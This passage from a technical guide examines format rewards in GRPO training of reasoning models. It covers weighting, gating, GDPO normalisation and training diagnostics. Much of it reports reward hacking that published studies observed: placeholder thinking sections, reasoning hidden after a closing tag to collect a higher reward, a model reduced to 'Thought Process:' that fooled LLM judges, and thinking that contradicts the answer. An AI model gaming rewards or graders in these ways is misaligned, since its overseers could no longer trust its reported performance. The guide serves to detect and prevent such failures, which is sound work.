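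The best published evidence for gating comes from an experiment with a length reward, which is also easy to earn. In *GDPO*, a paper from NVIDIA, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on mathematics, rewarding it for correct answers and for staying under 4,000 tokens. Lowering the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often answers exceeded the limit, but lowering it to 0.25 made a clear difference. They conclude that a model tends to maximise the easier reward whatever its weight.

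In the group-of-eight arithmetic, the weight cancels whenever all the answers in a group are equally right or wrong, so we would expect a similar result. Cancellation can't be the whole explanation, because the weight also had little effect under the paper's own method, where it doesn't cancel.

Giving the length reward only for correct answers raised accuracy on AIME from 50.2% to 53.3% with GRPO and from 53.1% to 57.7% with the paper's own method. The share of answers over the limit also rose, from 2.1% to 29.2% with GRPO and from 0.2% to 12.3% with the paper's method. A format bonus given only for correct answers would plausibly involve the same tradeoff, with better accuracy but more broken layouts, though the experiment didn't include one.

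**Giving malformed output nothing** is common where a program must find the answer in a particular place. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *LeTS*, trained models to search for information and used

$$r = \begin{cases} 0.9 \cdot \text{F1} + 0.1 & \text{if the format is correct} \\ 0 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

F1 measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the reference, from 0 to 1. An answer with an F1 of 0.5 earns 0.55 if the output is well-formed and nothing if it is malformed.

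Mistral uses the same numbers in *Magistral* (2025), its paper on the first Magistral models. A response must start with a think tag and contain exactly one pair of think tags. A mathematics answer must appear in a box after the thinking section, and a programming answer must include a code block. A response that fails any of these conditions earns 0 and isn't graded. One that passes earns 0.1, plus 0.9 if the answer is correct. Mistral reports a gain of nearly 50% on AIME 2024 from reinforcement learning alone, without worked reasoning examples, so strong results are possible with this rule. The paper's description of the reward includes no comparison with other weights.

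In the guess-or-explore example, this rule slightly favours the guess at 0.1, because the well-formed guess gets the base reward every time. It also scores a correct but malformed answer below a well-formed wrong one. In a group with one such correct answer and seven well-formed wrong ones, the correct answer gets an advantage of −2.65 under the standard GRPO that *LeTS* uses. The rule suits a model that already follows the layout most of the time. Models that don't may learn slowly, as happened with the strict check in *Search-P1*.

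Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) gives wrong answers a reward between −1 and −0.5, depending on their length. It replaces the accuracy reward with −1 if a think tag is missing or misused, and with −0.5 if the end-of-sequence token is missing. A correct answer with faulty think tags therefore scores the same as the worst wrong answer. The same ordering accompanied the collapse of Llama-3.1-8B in *SimpleRL-Zoo*. It does little harm if the model almost never breaks the format, because the override then seldom applies.

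Negative rewards can also create a loophole. *Interleaved Reasoning for Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies its accuracy reward only when the format is correct. Before weighting, a correct answer earns 2, a wrong one −1.5 and an unreadable one −2. A malformed output therefore avoids the penalty for a wrong answer. The separate format reward has to be larger than the weighted penalty, or the model would score higher by breaking the format when its answer is likely to be wrong.

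Some developers prefer a larger format reward. *TinyLLaVA-Video-R1* (2025) gives format and accuracy equal importance, but its format reward includes a bonus for longer thinking sections. Instead of simply adding the two rewards, the paper combines them so that the model has an incentive to write more only when its answer is correct.

A small added bonus is the most sensible start for a model that rarely uses the layout, provided the extractor can read answers without tags. Gating is better if the model already uses the layout but starts guessing to protect the bonus. The Magistral rule is simpler than either if most rollouts already comply and the receiving program can't use malformed output.

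### Normalising each reward separately

With ordinary GRPO, the developer sets a weight and the division by the standard deviation can remove its effect. Liu, Dong and colleagues propose normalising each reward on its own before adding them. Their method, GDPO, works in three steps:

1. For each group, it computes one set of advantages from the accuracy rewards alone and another from the format rewards alone.
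2. It multiplies each set by its weight and adds them.
3. It rescales the sums across the whole training batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

Their example has two rollouts and two pass/fail rewards. If one rollout passes one test and the other passes none, GRPO gives advantages of ±0.71. (They divide by the sample standard deviation, which makes the numbers smaller than the ±1 used above.) If the better rollout passes both tests, GRPO still gives ±0.71, but GDPO gives ±1.41 because that rollout is better on both tests.

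The next table compares the methods on groups of eight, using the same standard deviation as the earlier examples. The GDPO column leaves out the final rescaling across the batch.

| Group | GRPO | GRPO without the division | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong, half well formed | ±1 | $\pm w/2$ | $\pm w$ |
| One correct but malformed, seven wrong but well formed: advantage of the correct one | +2.65 for any $w$ below 1 | $0.875(1 - w)$ | $2.65(1 - w)$ |
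| All well formed, one correct: advantage of the correct one | +2.65 | +0.875 | +2.65 |

Under GDPO, a bonus of 0.1 gives a tenth of the format signal that a bonus of 1 gives, which is probably how most developers expect a weight to work. With a small weight, the model should therefore learn the layout more slowly under GDPO than under GRPO.

GDPO doesn't break every tie. Liu, Dong and colleagues describe three rollouts that each earn a total of 1, two from one reward and the third from the other, and write that GDPO would give them non-zero advantages. But by their formulas, the advantages from the two rewards are exact opposites, so they add up to zero unless the weights differ. The same happens at $w = 1$ in the second row of the table.

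One study tested format compliance on a task where the model calls external tools. The model puts its reasoning in think tags and uses separate tags for the tool calls and the reply. The format reward is 0 or 1, and the reward for correct tool calls ranges from −3 to 3. The study trained two instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models for 100 steps with four rollouts per question, and repeated every setting five times. The table gives average results on a public benchmark of tool calls.

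| Model and method | Correct format | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, before training | 4.74% | 17.88% |
| 1.5B, GRPO | 76.33% | 30.18% |
| 1.5B, GRPO without the division | 0% | 29.26% |
| 1.5B, GDPO | 80.66% | 32.81% |
| 3B, before training | 58.37% | 31.90% |
| 3B, GRPO | 81.64% | 39.20% |
| 3B, GDPO | 82.23% | 40.87% |

The change of method improved the 1.5-billion-parameter model by 4.3 points in format and 2.6 in accuracy, and the larger model by 0.6 in format and 1.7 in accuracy. With five runs per setting, these averages are more trustworthy than most results on format rewards, but a gain of 0.6 points is still too small to rely on.

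In the run without the division, the model learned to call tools nearly as well as with GRPO, yet it never produced the required layout. Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. The relative sizes of the rewards may also have contributed. A difference in format is worth 1 point and a difference in correctness up to 6, and without the division the format signal stays small even in groups where correctness doesn't vary.

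Mistral also subtracts the group's mean without dividing by its standard deviation, then rescales across a minibatch. With its format reward of 0.1, an all-wrong group in which half the outputs are well formed gives advantages of ±0.05 before rescaling, while a well-formed group in which half the answers are correct gives ±0.45. This weak format signal is less of a problem for Magistral because a malformed output can't earn the accuracy reward either. If a developer uses the same normalisation with a small added bonus, malformed outputs can still earn the accuracy reward, so the weak signal matters more.

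*BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on training models to caption images, proves more generally that adding rewards before normalising them gives many different combinations of rewards the same advantage. This is a defect only if the developer cares about the combination as well as the total. If the developer values a point of format as much as a point of accuracy, equal totals should get equal advantages.

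The case for GDPO is also less settled than the benchmark results suggest. Verma calls his chapter on it "The Per-Channel Idea That Failed". GDPO is reasonable to try when the layout has several parts and ordinary GRPO leaves format compliance too low. For a pair of think tags, changing the reward rule is simpler than changing the optimiser.

### What to plot

A single curve of total reward can't show what the model is learning. If the format and accuracy rewards are each worth 1, an average total of 1 could mean that every answer is correct but no output has the tags, or that every output has the tags but no answer is correct. The two rewards should be plotted separately, and the accuracy curve should count correct answers wherever they appear in the output, even if the training reward doesn't.

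It also helps to record how many groups have rollouts with different accuracy rewards, and how many have rollouts that differ only in format reward. Mistral discards groups in which every rollout has the same total reward, but this filter keeps a group whose answers are all wrong if only some of them follow the format. Early in a run on hard questions, such groups may make up much of a batch, and the loss will look healthy while the model learns only about tags.

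The remaining curves worth plotting are output length, the number of actions per output and the share of outputs cut off at the length limit. The training program already has the data for all of these.

### Format rises quickly and stays high

With an instruction-tuned model, the format reward normally rises before accuracy does. In *Format Reward Function in GRPO Training Doesn't Stabilise*, a post on Hugging Face's forum, a developer describes training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with format and accuracy rewards. The format reward rose quickly to nearly 1 before accuracy began to improve. Once the format reward is that high, the bonus has had most of its effect.

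A model that learns the layout from examples should start near that level. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter research model on about 16,000 examples written by GPT-5, keeping only those that followed the expected formats for tool calls and answers. They then included a format reward in reinforcement learning. After this fine-tuning, the format reward should saturate early and mostly correct lapses.

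They apply the same reasoning to their main reward, which comes from written grading criteria. They remove a criterion if every rollout for a question gets the same score on it, because it doesn't distinguish good rollouts from bad ones. A saturated format reward doesn't either, but leaving it on does almost no harm, so removing it is optional.

The developer should check accuracy while the format reward rises. In the mathematics runs by Liu, Dong and colleagues, the model reached the maximum length reward within about 100 steps, and accuracy fell over the same period. If accuracy dips, the developer should look at output length and the number of actions. A drop in either suggests that the model has switched to a safer way of answering, as in *FrameThinker*, and that the bonus should be smaller or gated. If neither drops, the dip may pass without any change.

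### Format reaches 1 and accuracy stays near 0

Verma says the failure people report most often in the community threads he reviewed starts with an easy reward, which the developer adds so that the model has something to learn before it can solve the problems. The model learns to box a confident answer but keeps getting it wrong, and the total reward rises as if training were working. Verma attributes this to the incentive, since the model earns the reward it can get, and he recommends giving the bonus only when the answer is correct.

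In GRPO, the format bonus cancels out once every rollout is well formed, so it stops affecting training. If accuracy still doesn't move, either the groups contain no correct answers to reinforce or the extractor isn't finding them. The bonus may have taught the model to guess earlier in training, which gating the bonus on correctness would prevent. Gating won't help a model that produces no correct answers, but it would make the reward curve flat instead of misleading, so the problem would be easier to diagnose.

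The developer should first check the accuracy reward against 20 or 30 outputs marked by hand. A format check can pass an output whose answer the extractor can't read, for example when the check covers only think tags but the extractor needs a boxed answer. Verma's first run on a simple number puzzle earned no reward because the length limit cut off every output. He now checks whether outputs are finishing, whether the extractor is finding answers, and whether rewards vary within groups before he changes the algorithm.

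If the measurement is right, sampling 64 answers to each of a few dozen training questions will show whether the starting model can solve these problems at all. If some answers are correct, larger groups or an easier selection of questions will make correct answers appear during training. If none are, the model needs easier problems, fine-tuning, or partial credit for answers that are nearly right.

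A model can be learning even when its average accuracy is low. Verma trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with a reward for correctness alone and eight rollouts per question. In about 70% of the steps, the reward and loss were exactly 0 because every answer in the batch was wrong. He nearly stopped the run, but the average reward in the remaining steps was 0.48, and the model was learning from them. If he had added a format bonus, many of the zero-reward steps would at first have trained the model to use the tags, and the loss would no longer have shown how little mathematics it was learning.

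### Format levels off below 1 or swings up and down

In the forum post, the format reward settled at about 0.96 instead of reaching 1, although supervised fine-tuning on well-formed examples took the same model to nearly 100%. The poster suggests a cycle in which the format reward produces no advantage once all the rollouts in a group comply, while the penalty for drifting from the reference model still pulls the model back towards its earlier behaviour, which didn't include the tags. Errors then reappear, the advantage returns, and the model learns the format again.

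The theory fits the GRPO objective. At 96% compliance, if failures are independent, all four rollouts comply in about 85% of groups, so most groups give no format signal. In a group with one failure and equal accuracy rewards, the failed rollout gets an advantage of −1.73, which is a strong correction. The two forces could balance a little below full compliance. With eight rollouts per question, only 72% of groups would have no failures, so corrections would come more often.

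But a constant 4% failure rate would also produce an average of 0.96. Some outputs may run into the length limit, or the check may reject good outputs that mention a tag in their reasoning. Random sampling will also occasionally produce an unlikely token. The developer should read the failures first and sort them by cause, since truncated outputs and false rejections are easy to recognise.

If neither explains the failures, a short run with the drift penalty set to zero tests the poster's theory directly. *Magistral* and *FrameThinker* both train without that penalty, so it couldn't explain a similar pattern in a setup like theirs. Sampling at a lower temperature makes unlikely tokens rarer, which shows whether the remaining errors come from chance. If the developer needs 100% compliance in the finished product, fine-tuning briefly on well-formed outputs may be easier than raising the bonus.

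## Empty, placeholder and omitted thinking sections

A format reward close to 1 shows that the model writes the tags, but not that it reasons between them. The thinking section can be empty, with nothing but spaces or line breaks between the tags. It can hold a placeholder, meaning a stock phrase or a few tokens such as "Thought process:". The model can also omit the section and give only its answer.

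Most format checks catch only omitted thinking sections, not empty or placeholder ones. The table shows the results of three of the earlier checks on responses to the question 12 × 13. `TO` and `TC` are the think tags, `AO` and `AC` are the answer tags, and `w` stands for some working.

| Thinking section | Written out | Whole match | Count | Strict check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real working | `TO w TC AO 156 AC` | 1 | 1 | 1 |
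| Empty | `TO TC AO 156 AC` | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Placeholder | `TO Thought process: TC AO 156 AC` | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Omitted | `AO 156 AC` | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

A regex with `.*` between the think tags accepts an empty thinking section. Changing `.*` to `.+` requires at least one character, but a single space is enough. Requiring a visible character rejects the space but still accepts a full stop.

The code in *Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026), a paper on visual reasoning, can give the format reward to responses with no reasoning. For two Qwen2.5-VL models, the check requires a pair of think tags followed by a box, but the pattern between the tags is `.*`, which also matches empty text. Three other models don't write the opening think tag, so their check requires only a box. For these three, a box with no reasoning earns the same format reward as a full derivation.

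### When dropping the reasoning costs nothing

A loose format check doesn't by itself train the model to stop reasoning. Outputs with and without real reasoning both earn the format bonus, so it cancels within the group, and the accuracy reward favours whichever kind is correct more often.

Suppose outputs with reasoning are correct with probability $a_t$ and pass the format check with probability $c_t$. For outputs without reasoning, the probabilities are $a_d$ and $c_d$. With an accuracy reward of 1 and an added bonus of $w$, dropping the reasoning earns more on average when

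$$w\,(c_d - c_t) > a_t - a_d$$

The left side is usually positive, because long reasoning is more likely to be cut off. If reasoning raises accuracy from 75% to 80% but lowers the pass rate from 100% to 90%, outputs with reasoning and direct answers receive the same reward at $w = 0.5$. At higher values of $w$, the direct answer receives more, as the safe guess did in the earlier example.

The right side shrinks to zero when the model can answer correctly without any working. It also shrinks when the model puts its working elsewhere, such as in the answer section, where it helps just as much. And if the grader accepts outputs that contain no answer, the model can still earn the accuracy reward without answering correctly.

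A tag-only reward can work well when reasoning clearly helps and the model has nowhere else to put it, as R1-Zero's increasingly long outputs suggest. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) also reports longer reasoning in a small vision-language model with no prior fine-tuning, using a format reward of +1 for the tags. Its template supplies the stock phrase "Let me solve this step by step" before the opening think tag, and the model still went on to reason.

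Some developers want empty thinking sections. *Think or Not?* (2025) lets a vision-language model put just two line breaks between the tags when it doesn't need to reason. GRPO then compares rollouts with and without reasoning for the same question. This comparison works only while the model still produces both kinds of rollout, because a group of eight rollouts with empty sections can't show whether reasoning would have helped.

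### Making the thinking section optional

In *Policy Optimization Prefers The Path of Least Resistance*, Sanyal, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) make the much broader claim that reinforcement learning discards explicit reasoning whenever the reward allows it, even when this makes the answers worse.

In one study, researchers trained six open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters under two format rewards. The strict reward accepts only a thinking section followed by an answer section with a boxed answer. The composite reward also accepts several alternating thinking and answer sections, or an answer section alone. A separate reward gives 3 points for a correct answer and subtracts 5 for a wrong or unreadable one.

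Every model trained with the composite reward ended up writing only an answer section. The table shows the six models' average accuracy on each task, in percent.

| Task | Strict | Composite | Models that scored higher with composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.7 | 82.8 | 1 of 6 |
| Competition programming (rStar-Coder) | 68.6 | 65.8 | 1 of 6 |
| Logical reading comprehension (ReClor) | 77.8 | 73.1 | 0 of 6 |
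| Planning and mystery problems | 73.3 | 70.3 | 1 of 6 |

The composite reward did better in 3 of the 24 comparisons, each time by less than 1 point, and worse in the other 21, by as much as 8.2 points. The average loss over all 24 was 3.6 points. Sanyal and colleagues call these results mixed in one place and a substantial loss in another. The second description is more accurate, since 21 losses in 24 comparisons are unlikely to be due to chance.

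The disappearance of the thinking section is less surprising, because the composite reward gives the full format reward to an answer section alone. The models adopted one of the layouts the developers had approved rather than exploiting a loophole.

The reward sizes help explain why the models adopted the answer-only layout. A correct answer earns 8 more reward points than a wrong one, and under the composite reward a valid layout earns 7 more than an invalid one. If we take the strict and composite accuracies as estimates of $a_t$ and $a_d$, the average accuracy gap of 3.6 percentage points lowers the expected reward by about 0.29. The model makes up that loss if answer-only outputs pass the format check about 4 percentage points more often. For the largest gap, 8.2 percentage points, they would have to pass about 9 percentage points more often.

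Such a difference is plausible early in training, when the model still makes mistakes with a four-tag layout. It should disappear once the model can write both layouts reliably, and reasoning would then earn more reward. The models may have stopped sampling thinking sections before reaching that point, much as *FrameThinker*'s model stopped requesting video frames. If so, the experiment shows that training can settle on a worse layout that was easier to learn at first, which is a useful warning but a narrower one than the paper's title suggests.

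It's also unclear how much reasoning the models lost. The composite pattern has a wildcard inside the answer section, so a model can do its working there. Qwen-2.5 7B still solved 85.5% of the grade-school problems, which seems high for a model of that size if it wrote only a number. The strict pattern also has a wildcard between the think tags, so it would have accepted an empty pair. The strict models' higher accuracy suggests, but doesn't prove, that they mostly used the thinking section.

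The paper's reported computing time is another reason for caution. The paper reports about 7.5 GPU-hours for a typical run and about 200 for the full set of experiments, but the table alone needs 48 trained models, which would take 360 GPU-hours at that rate.

### Do easier layouts always win?

The next experiment used three layouts, each adding a requirement to the one before. The easy layout required a boxed answer anywhere in the output, the medium layout required the box to be inside answer tags, and the hard layout also required a thinking section before the answer tags. An output in the hard layout therefore received all three rewards, which were equal in the first version.

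The reward for the easy layout rose first and levelled off within 200 to 300 steps. The medium layout followed, then the hard one. Sanyal and colleagues interpret this as a law that models learn the simplest requirement first.

Part of that order is guaranteed. Every output that passes the hard check also passes the medium and easy ones, so the hard layout's pass rate can never be higher than theirs. The delays between the curves are a real finding, since nested checks would also allow the medium pass rate to rise before the easy one levelled off.

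The paper is also inconsistent about how the experiment ended. Its introduction says the models never learned the hard layout, but its results section says they learned it last, with the curve for that layout climbing once they had made substantial progress on the medium one. If the results section is right, the models did learn to write a thinking section when the reward favoured it.

A second version gave 1 point for the easy layout, 2 for the medium and 4 for the hard. The easy layout again came first, but after 150 to 200 steps the other two rose almost together. This doesn't fit the abstract, which says the collapse to a simpler format persisted even when the full layout earned up to four times as much.

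The incentive may also have been much weaker than fourfold. Each check takes away 4 points when an output fails it. If the total includes those penalties, as the paper's formulas imply, the rewards are:

| Output | Easy | Medium | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No box | −4 | −4 | −4 | −12 |
| Box only | 1 | −4 | −4 | −7 |
| Box inside answer tags | 1 | 2 | −4 | −1 |
| Full layout | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |

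Adding a box gains 5 points, moving it into answer tags gains another 6, and adding the thinking section gains another 8, so the last step is worth only 1.6 times as much as the first. One sentence in the appendix suggests that the total counts only the layouts an output satisfies, in which case the steps would be worth 1, 2 and 4 points.

In the third version, an output could satisfy only one of the three layouts, and all three earned the same reward. Every run converged on the easy layout, while the rewards for the other two stayed flat throughout. Sanyal and colleagues describe this as the clearest evidence of a built-in preference for simplicity.

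The easy layout accepts any text that ends with a box. An output can contain pages of working, or even a complete thinking section, before the box and still count as easy. The models' choice of the easy layout therefore doesn't show whether they stopped reasoning. The hard pattern, as printed, also fails to match if there is a space or line break between the closing think tag and the opening answer tag.

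The flat curves suggest a simpler explanation, that the models almost never produced the other two layouts. The GRPO runs sampled five rollouts per question. If half of a model's outputs end in a box, about 97% of groups contain at least one boxed output. If 1% of its outputs have the hard layout, about 5% of groups contain an example of it. Training then reinforces the common layout far more often, and the rare one becomes rarer. A simple but unfamiliar layout would produce the same result.

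The last experiment used the composite reward again and varied the weight of the KL term in GRPO's objective, which penalizes drift from the starting model. With a weight of 0.1, the model drifted far, its outputs became short, and its reward rose. With a weight of 0.3, it drifted less and earned less reward. In one run, the drift jumped at about step 600, just before the reward rose and the outputs shortened.

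These results show that the model learns the answer-only habit in training, and that a strong enough penalty can prevent it. That doesn't make the penalty a good remedy, because it holds back every change from the starting model, including improvements in reasoning, and a model that starts without think tags would be slower to learn them.

### Stock phrases that a model judge accepts

*Logic-RL* reports placeholder text as one of several exploits, but the most extreme measured case is in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025). That training run had no think tags and used a model judge instead of a rule-based answer check. The trained model's whole output shrank to the kind of phrase that usually opens reasoning.

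Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct compared each output with the reference answer and replied yes or no, which set the reward. During training, the outputs shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. When the researchers then gave the trained model 5,000 new questions, it output only "Thought Process:" for 94.26% of them and only "Let's solve this problem step by step." for another 3%. The judge marked about 90% of these outputs correct.

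A rule-based extractor would have found no answer in any of these outputs and given no reward. The failure was therefore in the accuracy reward, and on a reward curve it would have looked like success. A developer who pairs a format check with a judge like this one could see both rewards rise while the model writes only one phrase between the tags.

Zhao and colleagues then tested ten such outputs, including a single space and a colon, on twelve judges. The table shows how often, in percent, six of those judges accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer.

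| Judge | GSM8K | MATH | AIME 1983–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 90.9 | 87.8 | 82.3 |
| LLaMA3-70B-Instruct | 86.5 | 88.7 | 91.1 |
| GPT-4o | 21.1 | 22.3 | 1.5 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2.6 | 23.8 | 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.7 | 24.2 | 3.9 |
| Their own judge, 7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

These judges date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the exact rates won't carry over to current models. The lack of a pattern is more instructive than the rates. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model was fooled far more often than the 7-billion one, and a judge that did well on one benchmark could do badly on another. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges tend to solve the problem themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of the output they were supposed to grade.

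### Reasoning after the closing tag

The opposite mismatch occurs when the thinking section is empty but the model reasons anyway. In *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking*, Gan, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this mismatch in hybrid models, which learn to reason at length on hard questions and answer easy ones directly.

The template for these models prefills the opening think tag. If the model begins with the closing tag, the training program labels the output as non-thinking. The rewards are meant to discourage needless reasoning, so a correct answer earns 2 in a non-thinking output and 1 in a thinking output. A wrong answer earns −1 in a non-thinking output and 0 in a thinking output.

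The label depends only on that first tag, so the model can close the thinking section immediately and then reason at length. If an output has probability $p$ of being right, its average reward is $p$ when the program labels it as thinking and $2p - (1 - p) = 3p - 1$ when it doesn't, which is higher whenever $p$ is above one half. For a question that the model solves 80% of the time with reasoning and 50% of the time without, the average reward is 0.8 for reasoning inside the section, 0.5 for a direct answer, and 1.4 for reasoning after the closing tag.

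AutoThink, an earlier method with this kind of reward, shows the effect. After its first training stage, thinking outputs on AIME 2024 averaged 11,976 tokens and supposedly non-thinking outputs averaged 10,845. In one non-thinking output, the model closes the thinking section immediately, works through the problem with "Wait" and "Alternatively", writes a second closing tag and then gives the correct answer.

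Gan and colleagues then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with the same reward and measured the share of non-thinking outputs that contained words typical of reasoning. It was 3.9% after 100 steps, 17.9% after 300 and 94.2% after 500.

The remedy limits the length of non-thinking outputs separately for each question. The limit is twice the average length of the solutions after the closing tag in the rollouts that do reason, or 1,000 tokens if no rollout in the group reasons. Any non-thinking output over the limit earns −2, even if the answer is right. With this rule, 5.1% of non-thinking outputs contained reasoning words at step 500.

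The next table compares the method with other published models trained from the same starting model. Token counts and accuracy are averages over five mathematics benchmarks, except that Thinkless gave no non-thinking outputs on two of them.

| Method | What limits reasoning after the tag | Tokens per non-thinking output | Accuracy, all outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoThink, first stage | Nothing | 5,876 | 34.5% |
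| AdaptThink, default setting | The same length limit for every question | 2,281 | 36.1% |
| Gan and colleagues | A length limit for each question | 837 | 41.0% |
| Thinkless | Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning | 402 | 36.1% |

A single length limit works poorly because full reasoning about an easy question can be shorter than a plain solution to a hard one. The accuracy column is weaker evidence for any one rule than the comparison within the team's own training, since the methods in the column differ in other ways. But that comparison relies on a list of words such as "Wait", and a model can reason without using them.

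A possible weakness of the limit is that it depends on the solutions the model writes in its thinking outputs. If those solutions grew longer, the limit would rise and leave more room for reasoning in the non-thinking outputs. The reward does not directly encourage this, but a developer using the rule should plot the limit over time.

With an ordinary format reward, an empty thinking section doesn't prove the model has stopped reasoning, so the developer should also measure the length of the text after the closing tag.

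### Requiring some content

The simplest remedy is to reject thinking sections with too little content. The function below goes further than the penalty for empty sections in *Structure Over Scale*. It requires at least 20 words, including at least 10 different ones that don't appear in the question, so a stock phrase, a copy of the question or a repeated phrase will fail. It should run only on outputs that have passed the tag check.

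```python
def has_content(out, question, least=20):
    words = out.split(TO)[1].split(TC)[0].lower().split()
    new = set(words) - set(question.lower().split())
    return len(words) >= least and len(new) >= least // 2
```

Two thinking sections for 12 × 13 show the limits of this approach:

- "I will read the problem carefully, identify the known quantities, choose a suitable method, carry out each step and check the result."
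- "12 × 13 = 12 × 10 + 12 × 3 = 120 + 36 = 156"

The minimum length rule accepts the first thinking section, which has 22 words but no reasoning about the question, and rejects the second, a complete derivation with only 17 words and symbols. Raising the minimum would reject more good reasoning, and the model could still pass by writing more filler. Once every rollout contains enough filler to pass, the rule gives no further learning signal.

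A low minimum length is still useful against empty sections and very short placeholders. The developer can look at the starting model's correct outputs and set the minimum below the shortest thinking section that contains real working.

For tasks with short answers, restricting the answer section to a number or an option letter is probably more effective. If the format check also forbids text outside the tags, the model can only write its working in the thinking section. Leaving that section empty then lowers accuracy on questions that need reasoning, so the accuracy reward discourages it without a separate check for reasoning. The model can still leave the section empty on questions it can answer directly, or when guessing earns enough reward.

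### Judging the content

A developer can also have another model judge whether the thinking section contains reasoning. This might catch filler that passes a word-count check, but the judge models that accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer could easily accept it as reasoning too.

Asking the judge to reason first doesn't reliably reduce false acceptance. Zhao and colleagues had judges explain their decision, sampled five verdicts and took the majority. The average false acceptance rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for the 7B version. Hiding the question from the judge worked much better on mathematics, reducing the 72B model's rate on GSM8K from 87.6% to zero. This is practical for comparing two answers, but a judge needs to see the question to assess whether reasoning is relevant.

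Training the judge on bad examples worked best. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 questions, had GPT-4o-mini write a solution to each, and kept only the first sentence of each solution. They labelled these fragments as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary grading examples. The resulting 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the ten test phrases 0.1% of the time on average and agreed with human graders as well as GPT-4o did.

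A developer could train a judge of thinking sections the same way, using sections cut off after the first sentence. The judge would learn to reject openers, but a model under training could switch to something else, such as a fluent derivation for a different problem. Zhao and colleagues note that they didn't study phrases from the end of reasoning, such as claims to have checked the result. The bad examples should therefore include reasoning copied from other questions, and the developer should add any new output that the judge wrongly accepts during training.

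In *Visionary-R1* (2025), a model describes an image before reasoning, and one reward depends on whether a language model judge can answer the question from the description alone. A vague placeholder would fail this test, but the model could pass by putting its answer in the description, so the judge's prompt includes an instruction to filter out reasoning and answers. The same test on a thinking section would have the same weakness, since a judge could answer 12 × 13 from a section containing only the number 156.

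*VIG* (2026) measures, without a judge, how far the image, and not just the preceding text, supports each token in the thinking section. It averages this over the section and gives the result ten times the weight of the format reward. Generic filler should score poorly because a model could write it without seeing the image. But a short description of the image could score well even if it is irrelevant to the question.

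### Fine-tuning first

Fine-tuning on worked examples makes well-formed reasoning common in the first rollouts, which matters if training mostly reinforces whatever the model already produces.

Thinkless had the shortest non-thinking outputs in the comparison above, and Gan and colleagues found fewer reasoning words in them than in those of their own model. But it needed a fine-tuning set of about 2 million examples generated by a 671-billion-parameter model, about 50 times as many examples as in its reinforcement learning set. After fine-tuning but before reinforcement learning, the model scored only about 10% on AIME 2024, compared with 28.6% for the model it started from.

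Teaching a single pair of tags should take far fewer examples, but a model fine-tuned to use them may still stop using them. *FrameThinker*'s model also learned from examples to make its requests, and later stopped making them. If an empty or filler section gets the same reward as real working, the reward does not encourage the model to keep the working during later training.

A few measurements will show whether any of these remedies is working. The training program can record the share of thinking sections with no visible text, the median length of the rest, and the length of the text after the closing tag. It can also count how often the most common thinking section appears across different questions. In the collapsed run that Zhao and colleagues describe, one two-word phrase made up 94% of all outputs. A count of identical texts would have revealed the collapse while accuracy as scored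 by the judge was still 90%.

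## Checking whether the thinking section does any work

A thinking section can be long, on topic and correctly tagged even when the answer doesn't depend on it. The remedies for empty and stock-phrase sections don't help here, because the section has plenty of text that looks like reasoning. The table shows four outputs for 12 × 13, one sound and three faulty.

| | Thinking section | Answer section |
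|---|---|---|
| Real working | 12 × 13 = 120 + 36 = 156 | 156 |
| Contradiction | 12 × 13 = 120 + 26 = 146 | 156 |
| Justified guess | 12 × 13 = 120 + 36 = 156 | 156 |
| Filler | I will choose a suitable method and carry out each step with care. | 156 |

All four have perfect tags and the right answer, so they earn the full format and accuracy rewards. The real working and the justified guess are even the same text. In the justified guess, the model had settled on 156 before it wrote the derivation and would have answered 156 whatever the derivation contained, whereas in the real working, a different derivation could have changed the answer. A format check uses only the finished output, so no rule about tags, length or wording can distinguish the two.

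The accuracy reward doesn't correct the fault either, because under GRPO a correct answer also makes the thinking before it more probable, including the sum that came to 146.

### Comparing the thinking with the answer

Contradictions are the easiest fault to find, since both halves are there to read. Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, had GPT-5 judge each output in three steps:

1. It finds the value that the thinking section concludes with.
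2. It copies the value in the answer section.
3. It decides whether the two mean the same thing. If the thinking reaches no conclusion, it records "None".

The judge doesn't see the reference answer on test questions, so it is less likely to read the right conclusion into vague thinking. Cao and colleagues count both a mismatch and a "None" as inconsistent.

They trained four Qwen models that accept images, using GRPO with an accuracy reward and a format reward weighted at 0.1. The table gives the percentage of inconsistent outputs on three benchmarks after training. The benchmarks cover spatial questions about images (CVBench), mathematics with figures (MathVista) and visual patterns (PuzzleVQA).

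| Model | CVBench | MathVista | PuzzleVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 17.8 | 74.9 | 100 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 9.6 | 16.1 | 30.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 10.4 | 10.1 | 32.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8.1 | 9.9 | 16.3 |

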